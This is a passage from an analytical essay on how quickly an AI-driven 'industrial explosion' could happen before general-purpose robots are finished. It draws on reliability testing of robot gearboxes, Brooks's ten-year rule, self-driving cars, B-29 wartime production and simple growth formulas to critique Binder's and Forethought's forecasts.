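| Share of work left to people | Greatest growth in output | Time at one doubling a year |
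|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1 year |
| 20% | 5 times | 2.3 years |
| 10% | 10 times | 3.3 years |
| 5% | 20 times | 4.3 years |
| 1% | 100 times | 6.6 years |

An industrial explosion may not have to wait for finished humanoids. If Timothy B. Lee is right that specialised machines will do 95 to 99 per cent of a job, and this holds across industry, output could grow 20 to 100 times without a humanoid.

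The result rests on two assumptions. The first is that the freed workers can do the remaining jobs. They may live in the wrong place or lack the skill, particularly if those jobs involve repairing machine tools. If only one in four of the 95 freed workers could take those jobs, about 29 people would be available instead of 100, and output could grow less than sixfold. But AI would also free people from office work, so the supply of workers could be much larger than today's production workforce.

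The other assumption is that the human share stays at one twentieth. The share has to be measured in hours, since one task in a list of twenty could easily take a fifth of the time. It could also rise as the economy changed. In an economy that doubled every year, about half of the machines would be less than a year old at any moment, compared with 5 per cent in an economy that only replaces a twentieth of its machines each year. If people still had to install and adjust each new machine, the fast-growing economy would need about ten times as much of that work per machine in use.

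Even if both assumptions hold, the twentyfold growth happens only once. After a little more than four years at Binder's pace, everyone would be busy with the remaining tasks. To keep doubling output every year after that, engineers would have to halve the human share every year, from 5 per cent to 2.5, then to 1.25. Binder may be right that AI would automate the last tasks in time, but that prediction depends on new inventions and is much less certain than his claim that output can grow a long way first.

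Nobody has measured the share, and Binder's figure of one in twenty is an illustration. FANUC's machining plants may well be below it already. Construction is certainly far above it, and an industrial explosion would involve a great deal of construction. The share that matters is the one across the whole loop, from the mine to the finished factory.

### People as a bridge

AI could also make the remaining workers more productive by directing them, as in the first of Forethought's three stages. This would suit the work left to people in a robot factory particularly well, because an inexperienced person already has the hands, sense of touch and balance that robot makers are struggling to build, but lacks knowledge, which an AI can supply.

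FANUC already uses a basic version in the factory that makes its wire-cutting machines, where it monitors assembly and testing in real time and gives workers instructions for each stage. A more capable system could watch a former office worker assemble a spindle, point out the next bolt, and notice a mistake before it caused problems. That would make Binder's assumption about retraining easier to satisfy.

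Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of the gain partly on studies which found that the best workers in a company produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one. If AI guidance doubled what each person achieved in the remaining twentieth of the work, output could grow fortyfold before labour ran short. But multiplying Binder's twentyfold by their full tenfold gain would be wrong, because their figure already includes a doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs.

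FANUC's cells run through nights and weekends, so machines could work around the clock while a day shift of people does the inspection, repairs and awkward assembly. The factory would need enough storage between stages to hold a night's output. It would also need to follow safety rules that wouldn't apply if it were empty. Davidson and Hadshar caution that the speed of the change would depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt.

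In 1980, the NASA team similarly thought that some tasks would prove harder to automate than expected, and that people would keep doing them for a long time for economic reasons. This was a serious difficulty for a lunar factory, where workers would be expensive and in danger, but industry on Earth has billions of potential workers nearby. Binder even thinks it plausible that more people would work in factories during the boom.

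### Redesigning the work for simple machines

The last way to close the gaps, and the one Binder expects, is to redesign products and processes so that simple machines can do the whole job.

FANUC's designers routinely standardise parts and plan for automated assembly from the start, and they talk to the production staff every day. At Tsukuba, a worker used to clamp each part to a fixture so that its rough edges could be removed. Engineers replaced this manual step with a large robot that holds and turns the part while a small robot does the finishing. Neither robot needs a dexterous hand.

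But somebody had to invent that arrangement, build it and discover which parts it suited. Somebody would have to do the same for a robot with no loose cables, or for a machine tool whose spindle an arm could assemble alone. Like Figure's new humanoid wrist, each redesign would need its own evidence of reliability, however quickly an AI produced the drawings.

In the lunar study, the NASA team calculated that such a redesign could cut the soil needed for full closure from 2,984 kg to 45 kg for each kilogram of output. The redesigned factory, which is limited to 18 common elements, exists only on paper.

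## How long finishing the design could take

How long it takes to finish a general-purpose robot depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking, which an advanced AI could speed up, and how much is waiting for parts to arrive, tests to finish and failures to appear.

| Job | What faster thinking could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical design | Compare thousands of arrangements of motors, gears and tendons | Building and measuring the best few |
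| Simulation | Run more cases, and choose them better | Measuring real friction, stretch and wear to put into the simulation |
| Control software | Write and train new controllers | Trying them on real robots |
| Failure analysis | Read every log and find the cause sooner | Waiting for the failure, then opening the machine |
| Tooling | Design moulds, fixtures and test rigs | Cutting the metal and adjusting the line |
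| Endurance | Plan better tests | Running parts until they wear out |

### What AI can design so far

AI already helps most with control software. For example, language models have trained controllers that let simulated robots stand and balance. Research on designing the robot's body is at an earlier stage. *RoboMoRe* (2025) uses a language model to optimise a robot's shape together with the reward, the score from which its controller learns. The earlier work it cites includes soft underwater swimmers and robots shaped for particular terrain, which are very different from a factory hand. *RobotDesignGPT* (2026) approaches the same problem with models that handle images as well as text.

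Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Language and Physics* that language models remain ineffective at designing robots for complex physical interactions, because the models reason in words and often propose bodies that make little physical sense. Their system designs continuum robots, which bend along their whole length like an elephant's trunk. It tests each design in a simulator and turns the resulting physical states into structured feedback, which the language model uses to revise the design. People also comment on the designs during this process.

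This is a sensible way to get good ideas faster, and it should improve as the models do. But a simulator can predict wear only if someone has measured how the materials wear. An AI-designed joint that outlasted a human-designed one in the same endurance test would be much better evidence. Chen and colleagues are still working on the earlier problem of producing physically possible designs.

### A test that takes a day and one that takes 625 days

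Suppose a customer wants a mean time between failures of at least 10,000 hours, and the maker wants to be 90 per cent confident that its robot achieves this. If failures strike at random and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in *T* robot-hours is:

*e*^(−*T*/10,000)

The test must be long enough that robots averaging more than one failure every 10,000 hours would have at most a 10 per cent chance of completing it without a failure. That requires 10,000 × ln 10, or about 23,000, robot-hours. Ten robots would need 96 days, but a thousand could finish in 23 hours. If one robot failed, the maker could reach the same confidence by extending the test to about 39,000 robot-hours in total, provided there were no more failures.

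An owner with many robots can therefore finish this test quickly. However, adding up hours from different units is valid only if nothing wears out, according to Reliability Analytics' *MTBF Test Time Calculation*.

Now suppose the robot has a gear that wears out after 15,000 hours. All thousand robots could pass the 23-hour test, because it would use only a fraction of a per cent of each gear's life. The gears would begin to fail after about 625 days of continuous running, or more than two and a half years at 16 hours a day. Adding another million robots to the test wouldn't make the gears fail any sooner. The only way to see the wear sooner is to run the gear under harsher conditions that wear it out in the same way.

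### When a harsher test is valid

If doubling the load made the gear wear 20 times as fast, the test would take a month instead of 625 days. The engineer would then have to convert the result back to normal conditions. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (2007) describes two grounds for doing this: a physical model of the failure that covers both conditions, or extensive experience with that kind of part, stress and failure. Engineers might have neither for a new kind of tendon in a new kind of hand.

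In *Accelerated Life Test and Performance Degradation Test of Harmonic Drive* (2025), engineers at two Chinese universities ran five strain-wave reducers, the compact gearboxes common in robot arms, until they failed. The reducers were rated for a turning force of 50 newton-metres.

| Reducers | Load | Running time before failure |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Twice the rated load throughout | 8.0, 7.6 and 6.0 hours |
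| One | 2 hours at twice the rated load, then 1.5 times | 8.3 hours |
| One | 2 hours at twice, 2 hours at 1.5 times, then the rated load | 166.9 hours |

The flexible toothed cup cracked from fatigue at both the rated load and the highest load. The reducers' stiffness fell in a roughly straight line at both loads, though faster at the higher one, and their precision worsened along curves of nearly the same shape. The engineers concluded that the harsher test had sped up the same failure instead of causing a new one. Earlier studies had used three to six times the rated load without checking whether the failure was the same.

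The experiment also shows that a lifetime is hard to predict even when reducers fail in the same way. Extending the trend from the two higher loads gives a life of about 12 hours at the rated load, less than a tenth of the last reducer's life. With only five samples, ordinary differences between reducers may explain much of the gap. An engineer would need to test many more reducers, including some at the normal load, before trusting the conversion between loads.

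That error would have made the part look worse than it was, but tests of lubricated parts can make them look better than they are. Lewis, Buttery and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerated Testing of Tribological Components*, review tests of bearings for spacecraft, which may have to turn for years. Turning a bearing faster to shorten the test thickens its oil film, so engineers raise the temperature to thin the oil again. But some changes depend on elapsed time as well as the number of turns. Oil evaporates, and the cage that holds the balls apart can keep soaking up oil for months, so a fast test may finish before the bearing starts to run dry. Lewis and colleagues warn that engineers sometimes can't be certain at the start that a test will be valid, even if the part goes on to reach its target life.

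A harsher test also finds only the failures it provokes. A test would have missed the loose circuit-board cable in Agility's Digit unless it made the robot crouch repeatedly. An AI might think of more such tests than a human team would, but some faults will probably appear only when robots do real work.

### Brooks's ten-year rule

In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks estimates that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it is cheap and works 99.9 per cent of the time. He estimates that each further "9" of reliability, such as going from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, takes another ten years. He has rarely seen a technology less than ten years past its demonstration in a robot that customers use.

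Brooks argues that most of the work remains after a demonstration. In the laboratory, graduate students help the robot through the task, and viewers of the video don't know how many attempts it took. A customer doesn't have that help when using the robot for the 8,354th time. Developers first have to learn where the method fails, then spend years finding the remaining problems and protecting against each one.

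If progress in general handling skills is measured from Physical Intelligence's "Olympic" tasks in December 2025, robots would do such tasks with 99.9 per cent reliability around the end of 2035 and 99.99 per cent around 2045. That would be a very long delay for forecasts in which robot numbers double every year.

But the rule is Brooks's impression from experience, and he hasn't published the cases behind it. His number has also changed. In an interview with Luckbox (2019), he said it takes 30 years to get from a laboratory demonstration to a practical product. The starting date is debatable too. Brooks notes that a researcher had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks in 1961, and sixty years later robots could barely fold a shirt. AgiBot already reports 99.9 per cent success at moving tablets in a factory, but that job is narrow, and simpler machines for it have long existed.

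The rule also describes development by people, often in small companies with few robots. It is a good reason to doubt such a company when it promises a finished humanoid in two years, but it is weaker evidence about a programme with thousands of test robots and an AI that can do most of the engineering.

### Self-driving cars since 2015

Self-driving cars are the closest recent precedent. According to Brooks's interview with Luckbox, a car drove itself along a motorway for ten miles at over 55 miles an hour in 1987. By the mid-2010s, dozens of start-ups had impressive demonstrations, and Understanding AI has collected some of the promises that followed. In 2015, Chris Urmson, who led the Google project that became Waymo, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son, who would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, would never need one. In 2016, Ford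 promised to have cars with no steering wheel in mass production by 2021, and Lyft's president expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years.

These dates passed long before driverless taxis became common. Waymo's public service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo is now expanding quickly, and in late October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, and people still can't buy a fully self-driving car.

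Self-driving cars eventually worked, about a decade after people thought they were nearly finished. Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, two roboticists quoted in Understanding AI, say that teaching robots to handle objects now feels like self-driving did in 2015. If the comparison holds, useful general-purpose robots would become common in the late 2030s.

Developers spent much of the decade on rare situations they hadn't foreseen. Brooks describes driverless cars that drove up to burning buildings and stopped, sometimes on top of the fire hoses. A robot in a closed factory would face far fewer surprises than a car in San Francisco, and its mistakes would seldom kill anyone, so its owner could accept a higher failure rate at first. But Waymo could start with a finished car, whereas a humanoid maker has to finish the hand and the software together. Whenever the hand changes, some of the experience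 with the old one is no longer useful.

### Why AI might finish sooner

Suppose a new hand needs three more redesigns. In each round, engineers spend six months on design and analysis, three months getting tools and parts, and six months running the hands to see what fails. The three rounds take 45 months. If an AI cut the design and analysis time to almost nothing, the rounds would still take 27 months. A final 15,000-hour run to check for wear would bring that total to about four years. If a valid, harsher test could replace the final run, the total would be about 28 months.

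If thinking took 40 per cent of a design project's time and waiting took the rest, eliminating the thinking would make the project only about 1.7 times as fast. The 40 per cent is invented, but the same calculation applies to any project that involves both. To go much faster, an AI would have to reduce the waiting as well.

An AI might finish the design of a robot hand sooner by working on many versions at once. A company with one team usually develops one hand at a time, whereas an AI could develop twenty in parallel and discard those that failed early. It could also test each tendon and joint separately before the whole hand was ready. It might learn more from each failure and need two rounds instead of three. However, one fault can prevent another from appearing, which limits how much time an AI could save. If a tendon always snaps after 500 hours, nobody can find out from that hand what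 would have happened to its gears at 5,000 hours.

Simply having more robots might save the most time. If a fault occurs at random about once in 100,000 robot-hours, a company with 20 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would see it once every 15 months on average, and might need years to recognise a pattern. A company with 10,000 such robots would see it about 400 times a year. Some of Brooks's ten years may therefore be the time a small company needs to collect enough failures.

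However, a fleet that large can exist only if somebody builds thousands of robots before the design is finished.

### Building first: the B-29

The United States had ordered 1,664 B-29s, long-range bombers that Boeing designed for the Army Air Forces, by the time the first one flew in September 1942, according to Nuclear Companion's *Manufacturing Marvel*. Each of the bomber's major features might normally have taken five years to test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-29's Battle of Kansas* (2012). It was the most expensive American programme of the Second World War, at about $3 billion, according to the same article.

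The main problem was the engine, the Wright R-3350. It had first run in 1937, but its maker had put it aside to mass-produce older models. It cooled badly, its upper cylinders got too little oil, and it contained a lot of magnesium, which fed any fire. *FLASHBACK*, Ortensie's history published by the US Air Force, describes how the aircraft entered service with these faults. The table lists them alongside monthly output figures from Nuclear Companion.

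| Date | Production | State of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| February 1943 | Prototypes only | An engine fire brings down the second prototype, killing everyone on board and 20 people on the ground |
| July 1943 | 7 in the month | First production aircraft |
| January 1944 | 54 in the month | Only 16 of 97 aircraft are serviceable |
| April 1944 | 51 in the month | 150 aircraft are ready for combat by the 15th |
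| May 1944 | 88 in the month | 29 have crashed by now, 14 of them directly because of the engines and related systems |
| July 1944 | 75 in the month | Researchers are still flight-testing changes to reduce engine heating |
| July 1945 | 375 in the month | Peak output |

The July 1944 flights took place at the government's engine laboratory in Cleveland, NASA recounts, a year after production had begun.

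Factories kept their production lines moving by sending incomplete aircraft to modification centres, where other workers brought them up to the latest standard. In March 1944, General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, came to Kansas to see the B-29 bombers he had been promised and found none ready for combat. Boeing sent 600 workers, and suppliers gave the B-29 priority over everything else. For about five weeks, crews replaced rudders, strengthened the structure and resoldered thousands of electrical connections. They did much of this outdoors in temperatures as low as −19°C, and could sometimes work for only 20 minutes before they had to warm up.

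The bombers they finished were still unreliable. Five crashed near Karachi in two days because the engines overheated in the hot climate. In June 1944, 68 set off to bomb the steelworks at Yawata in Japan, and 47 reached it. They did little damage, and seven aircraft were lost, mostly to operational failures, according to Ortensie. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the engine got its real testing in combat, where it brought down more B-29s than the Japanese did.

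Building the same aircraft in several factories added to the trouble. Workers corrected faults as they found them, and it was hard to pass each correction on to the other plants. In October 1944, planners had 75 modifications scheduled for aircraft from Boeing's Renton plant, but only 18 for those from Martin's Omaha plant. The Army Air Forces limited the confusion by grouping changes into blocks, so that a plant could build 50 or 100 identical aircraft before it had to change anything. A robot maker could group its design changes in the same way.

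Even so, the early start probably meant that the large bomber fleet of 1945 was ready sooner. While engineers worked on the engine, the factories trained tens of thousands of people, many of whom had never worked on an aircraft. The labour needed to build one B-29 fell from more than 150,000 hours to 20,000. Factories eventually made nearly 4,000, but only about 90 of those in 1943, when the design was at its worst. They built most of them after engineers had dealt with many of the faults.

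### When early production pays

Waiting costs an owner the work that the robots could have done in the meantime. Starting early risks an expensive repair to every robot already built. For each robot, an early start pays if:

*p* × *r* < *v* × *t*

Here *p* is the chance that the robot will need a repair, *r* is the cost of the repair, *v* is the value of having the robot for a month, and *t* is the number of months gained by starting early. Suppose a robot is worth $3,000 a month and starting early gains 12 months, worth $36,000. If there is an even chance that the $20,000 hands will need replacing, the expected cost is $10,000, and the owner should start. If there is an even chance of a fault that would mean scrapping a $100,000 robot, the expected cost is $50,000, and the owner should wait.

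Software faults are the cheapest to correct, because the maker can send the same update to every robot. A hand that bolts on at the wrist is also fairly easy to replace. Fixing a frame that cracks, or a joint that overheats because the body has no room for a larger motor, could cost almost as much as a new robot. Tesla's decision to build a production line while still working on the hand makes more sense if the next hand fits the same arm.

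The early months may also be worth less than they seem. A robot that can't yet do its job earns nothing, much like the B-29s of January 1944, most of which couldn't fly. It can still help train the workforce and expose faults, but the first few hundred robots provide most of that benefit.

Fast feedback matters as much as cheap repairs. If the number of robots doubles every *D* days and a fault takes *L* days to appear, the fleet grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) before anyone knows about the fault, and every robot in it has that fault.

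| Time until the fault appears | Fleet growth, doubling every year | Fleet growth, doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.06 times | 1.12 times |
| 180 days | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 625 days | 3.3 times | 11 times |

The faster the robots multiply, the more of them share any fault that takes a long time to appear. If an owner starts with 10,000 robots, a fault that appears within a month affects hardly any more than that. The gear that wears out after 15,000 hours would affect 33,000 robots if the fleet doubles once a year and 107,000 if it doubles twice a year.

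The owner can get some warning by running a few test robots nonstop. If the rest work 16 hours a day, the test robots' gears will wear out about ten months before any of the others. That is enough time to design a better gear and perhaps to make it, but the owner still has to fit it to every robot in the fleet.

People did that work on the B-29, and a single modification centre in Birmingham, Alabama, employed 5,200 of them. In December 1944, each aircraft from Renton needed an average of 30,000 hours of labour there, more than it eventually took to build one from scratch. By the following May, the average had fallen below 10,000 hours. Rework is also unusually hard to automate, because each machine arrives in a slightly different state and somebody has to take it apart before repairing it. An owner who builds unfinished robots in large numbers would therefore need many human mechanics, or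 robots that can already repair one another.

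## How an unfinished robot changes the growth calculation

Robots can multiply only if each one does enough work in its lifetime to pay for more than one replacement. Forecasts of yearly doubling assume that each robot does this easily. An unfinished robot might do it slowly or not at all, depending on its speed, its price and how long it lasts.

### Forethought's two estimates

Davidson and Hadshar base one of their estimates on a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year. The payback time, in which it earns its own price, is:

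$100,000 ÷ $240,000 per year = 0.42 years, or 5 months

This robot has to be very good. Davidson and Hadshar put American labourers' pay at $13 to $26 an hour. Even at $26, a labourer working every hour of the year would earn only about $228,000.

Taken alone, a five-month payback would let the number of robots double in less than five months, because the new robots would start earning before the old ones had paid for a complete second set. If the owner reinvested all the earnings continuously and nothing wore out, the doubling time would be 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the payback time, or three and a half months. Davidson and Hadshar's corrections raise the estimated doubling time to about a year, more than three times as long.

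Their other estimate doesn't depend on the price of a humanoid. American factories contain about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and produce about $2.6 trillion of value added a year, which is the value of their output minus what they buy from other companies. If machines did all the work and the owners reinvested all the value added, the owners could pay for a second set of factories in about two years. But much of the value added now goes to wages, so the owners could reinvest it all only if robots had replaced the workers at little cost.

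The summary table in Davidson and Hadshar's appendix contains two slips, though its results are still right. Both fractions are upside down, with the yearly value on top, and the manufacturing figures are in billions of dollars instead of trillions. Trillions are also consistent with Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which gives a figure of about $27 trillion for all private buildings and equipment in the United States.

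A bigger discrepancy is that Davidson and Hadshar settle on a doubling time of about a year in their main text but end their appendix with "a few years". Over a decade, robots would multiply about a thousandfold if they doubled every year, but only tenfold if they doubled every three years.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the faster end of the range, partly because people and existing factories would help to make the first robots. They also point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong. From past surges in demand, Denain and Rivière infer that output of robotic arms and other established machines could double every 10 to 16 months. These are useful precedents for making one product quickly, but weaker ones for a whole economy that reproduces itself, because the makers of solar panels could draw workers, metal and electricity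 from an economy far larger than their own industry.

### When a robot can pay for its replacement

A short formula gives the point at which robots begin to multiply. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of the forecasts:

growth rate = (yearly value of work ÷ cost of robot) − (1 ÷ lifetime in years)

doubling time = 0.693 ÷ growth rate

The growth rate is the number of new robots that each robot can pay for in a year, minus the share of robots that wear out in a year. If the rate is negative, robots wear out faster than their work can replace them.

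Suppose an hour of work at human speed is worth $20. A robot that works at half human speed for 5,000 hours a year does $50,000 of work. If it costs $60,000 and lasts four years, the growth rate is 0.83 − 0.25 = 0.58 a year, and the number of robots doubles in about 1.2 years.

Now suppose the robot works at a quarter of human speed for 3,000 hours a year, costs $200,000 and lasts three years. It does $15,000 of work a year, and the growth rate is 0.075 − 0.333 = −0.26. Over its life, it does $45,000 of work, less than a quarter of the price of its replacement. Production could still rise as long as investors paid for it. Without their money, the number of robots would halve about every 2.7 years.

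Both robots are plausible. McKinsey estimates that the parts for a typical humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000. Robots have typically taken three to ten times as long as people to handle objects, so even the $60,000 robot is faster than most.

The next table starts with the $60,000 robot and changes one thing at a time to the value for the $200,000 robot.

| Change | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
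|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Lasts 3 years instead of 4 | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Works 3,000 hours a year instead of 5,000 | 0.25 | 2.8 years |
| Works at a quarter of human speed instead of half | 0.17 | 4.2 years |
| Costs $200,000 instead of $60,000 | 0 | Never doubles |
| All four | −0.26 | Shrinks |

Cost has the largest effect here partly because it changes the most. Halving a robot's speed or working hours would have the same effect as doubling its cost. Lifetime matters less for a robot that earns well. Halving the $60,000 robot's life to two years would raise its doubling time to 2.1 years, whereas halving its speed would raise it to 4.2. But a short life can be decisive for a robot that barely covers its costs. If the same robot worked at a quarter of human speed, the number of robots would grow slowly with a four-year life and shrink with a two-year life.

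I think speed deserves the most attention, because the measured range includes the point at which growth stops. With its other figures unchanged, the $60,000 robot can only just replace itself at 15 per cent of human speed, or nearly seven times as long as a person takes. If it takes three times as long, the number of robots doubles every 2.3 years, but if it takes ten times as long, the number shrinks. Cost also varies widely, but making more robots is a well-tested way to reduce it.

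The formula leaves out maintenance. Benjamin Todd allows a third of the robot's price each year for it, which would raise the $60,000 robot's doubling time to 2.8 years, more than twice the formula's figure. Mistakes would lengthen it further, because a robot that ruins an expensive part has to do many hours of good work to make up for the loss.

### The missing factories and materials

The formula also leaves out the factories and materials needed to build more robots. This doesn't matter much at first, because the price of a robot already includes the cost of its metal and a share of its maker's factory. But once robot production outgrew the existing suppliers, the robots' owner would have to pay for new gear factories, mines and power stations, then wait for them to open.

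Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* has a simple way to include the wait. If new equipment starts work some time after its owner pays for it, the equipment that arrives today comes from the earnings of a smaller economy in the past. For the $60,000 robot with a wait of nine months (0.75 years), enough for a quickly built factory in China, the growth rate *g* has to satisfy:

*g* = 0.83 × *e*^(−0.75*g*) − 0.25

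The solution is about 0.38, so the wait raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 1.8 years.

Another weakness is the fixed value of $20 an hour. If an owner had a million robots and only enough machine tools for half of them, an extra hour of robot labour would be worth almost nothing. A forecast for the whole economy therefore has to include everything the robots work with.

### Binder's input-output method

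Binder's calculation includes those factories and materials. For example, in an invented economy that makes only machinery, each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials, and another 6 cents replaces worn-out equipment. That leaves 54 cents to invest in growth. If it takes 90 cents of buildings and equipment to produce a dollar of output a year, the economy can grow at a rate of 0.54 ÷ 0.90 = 0.6 a year, doubling about every 1.2 years.

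The real calculation in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers 398 industries that buy from one another. It uses a method developed by von Neumann, and if people consume nothing, the equation is:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* is a list of every industry's yearly output, and *g* is the growth rate. *A*, *D* and *K* are tables with an entry for each pair of industries. For each dollar of output, *A* gives the materials used up, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *K* the buildings and equipment in use. Binder looks for the mix of industries that allows the highest growth rate. In that mix, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of output and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent, while most consumer services disappear.

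Input-output tables have a good record when the production methods are known. According to Binder, the economist Wassily Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. But Leontief's industries already existed, while Binder also has to add an industry that makes capable robots and another that runs the data centres to control them.

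### What happens if robots cost ten times more

In his main case, Binder assumes a $30,000 robot. He then makes both the robots and the computing ten times as expensive.

| Cost of robots and computing | Doubling time with plants run as now | Doubling time with plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Main case | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Ten times the main case | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |

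If plants run as they do now, ten years of growth would multiply output by about 270 in the main case, but only by about 27 if costs were ten times higher. Binder therefore goes too far when he writes in his essay that a tenfold increase in costs would not affect the growth rate significantly. But he is right that in either case the economy would grow far faster than any economy does today.

The result depends little on price because robots make up only 1.4 per cent of output in the fast-growing economy, and data centres 0.5 per cent. Most of the investment goes into buildings, machinery and metal, which the economy would need even if labour were free. Other assumptions matter at least as much. Binder finds that, with plants running day and night, costlier mining and fuel, construction delays and a plausible amount of consumption together lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 2.2 years.

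These results also depend on how much work each robot does. In the model, a $30,000 robot replaces about four full-time workers because it works nearly every hour of the year at full human speed, so it costs about $7,500 per worker replaced. The two robots in the earlier examples cost much more per worker replaced, assuming a full-time worker works 2,000 hours a year.

| Robot | Workers replaced | Robot cost per worker replaced |
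|---|---|---|
| Binder's main case | About 4 | $7,500 |
| Binder's tenfold case | About 4 | $75,000 |
| $60,000, half human speed | 1.25 | $48,000 |
| $200,000, quarter of human speed | 0.375 | About $530,000 |

Binder's conclusion therefore holds for a mediocre robot. The $60,000 robot costs about six times as much per worker as he assumes, which is within the range he tested. The $200,000 robot costs about seven times as much as even his tenfold case, so his calculation does not support fast growth with a robot that poor.

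The cost of computing is even less certain. Binder relies on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. When a reader asked about bottlenecks, Binder replied that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth substantially, although he expected those costs to fall quickly.

### Price and ability

Raising the price of robots in the model still assumes that they can do the job. If no robot can route a cable through another robot's forearm, a person has to do it, whatever the robots cost, and the number of people eventually limits growth again.

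Robots' small share of output measures how much of the economy's effort goes into making them, not how much the economy depends on them. In Binder's model, robots account for 1.4 per cent of output but replace all the physical labour in every industry. An economy couldn't do without them, even though it could easily afford to spend ten times as much on them.

Binder's most optimistic results depend even more on good robots. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he estimates output could double every four to eight months if producers redesigned their methods for an economy with very cheap labour. They could drop offices that exist only for human staff, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and go back to older methods that need more workers and less equipment. He assumes robots and computing would replace a worker for about 8 per cent of today's wage. If the robots cost several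 times more per worker replaced, many of the older methods would lose their advantage.

### A late start is different from slow growth

If the robot isn't finished when advanced AI arrives, its owner can wait for a better one or start copying a poor one. Waiting delays growth, while copying a poor robot lowers the growth rate. The effects differ greatly over time, as this table of output relative to its starting level shows.

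| Years after advanced AI arrives | Starts at once, doubles every year | Starts three years late, doubles every year | Starts at once, doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 128 times | 32 times |
| 20 | About 1 million times | About 131,000 times | 1,024 times |

If an economy that doubles every year starts growing three years late, it reaches each level of output three years late. Once growth begins, its output on any given date is one-eighth of what it would have been without the delay. If growth instead starts on time but output doubles only every two years, the shortfall keeps widening. The delayed economy overtakes the slower-growing one six years after the original start date.

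Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that the amount of early investment also mainly affects the starting date. Binder imagines investors putting part of today's output into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output would double in about five years if they invested 13 per cent of GDP each year, and in about twelve if they invested 0.1 per cent. The long-run growth rate would be the same in both cases, because it depends on how fast the automated sector can reproduce itself.

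Even with finished robots, the economy's first doubling would be slow, because today's economy makes too few machines for rapid growth. Binder uses energy production as a proxy for the size of the whole economy. With plants run as they are now, energy production first doubles after 4.3 years, and the next two doublings take 1.9 and 1.5 years. Finishing a robot would add years to this timeline, though any power stations and machine-tool factories people built in the meantime would offset some of the delay.

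Advocates and sceptics often disagree about the delay before growth begins. In Cotra and Lee's debate, the sceptic estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion good robots. Even if the first 10,000 robots already existed, meeting that estimate would require their number to double every 7 to 18 months, which is close to the pace that Binder and Forethought expect. The sceptic mainly doubts that anyone is close to having the prototype.

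Copying a poor robot could be worse than waiting for a better one. Suppose one owner starts now with the $60,000 robot, which works at a quarter of human speed, and doubles the fleet every 4.2 years. A rival with the same resources waits three years for a version that works at half human speed and doubles the fleet every 1.2 years. The rival has as many robots as the early owner only about 14 months after starting. But if the early owner can upgrade the old robots cheaply when the better version appears, the early owner will have about 65 per cent more robots than the rival, a lead of about ten months.

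The early owner might also hope that experience would make the robots cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. For the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings. Three doublings would take more than twelve years at the slow robot's initial pace. Robots that multiply slowly therefore also get cheaper slowly, unless outside investors pay for more of them.

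Binder considers a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error", because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but a delay matters more when countries are competing. Binder also points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. At that rate, if two equal countries had the same AI and one finished a usable robot three years before the other, it would have eight times its rival's output by the time both were growing at full speed.
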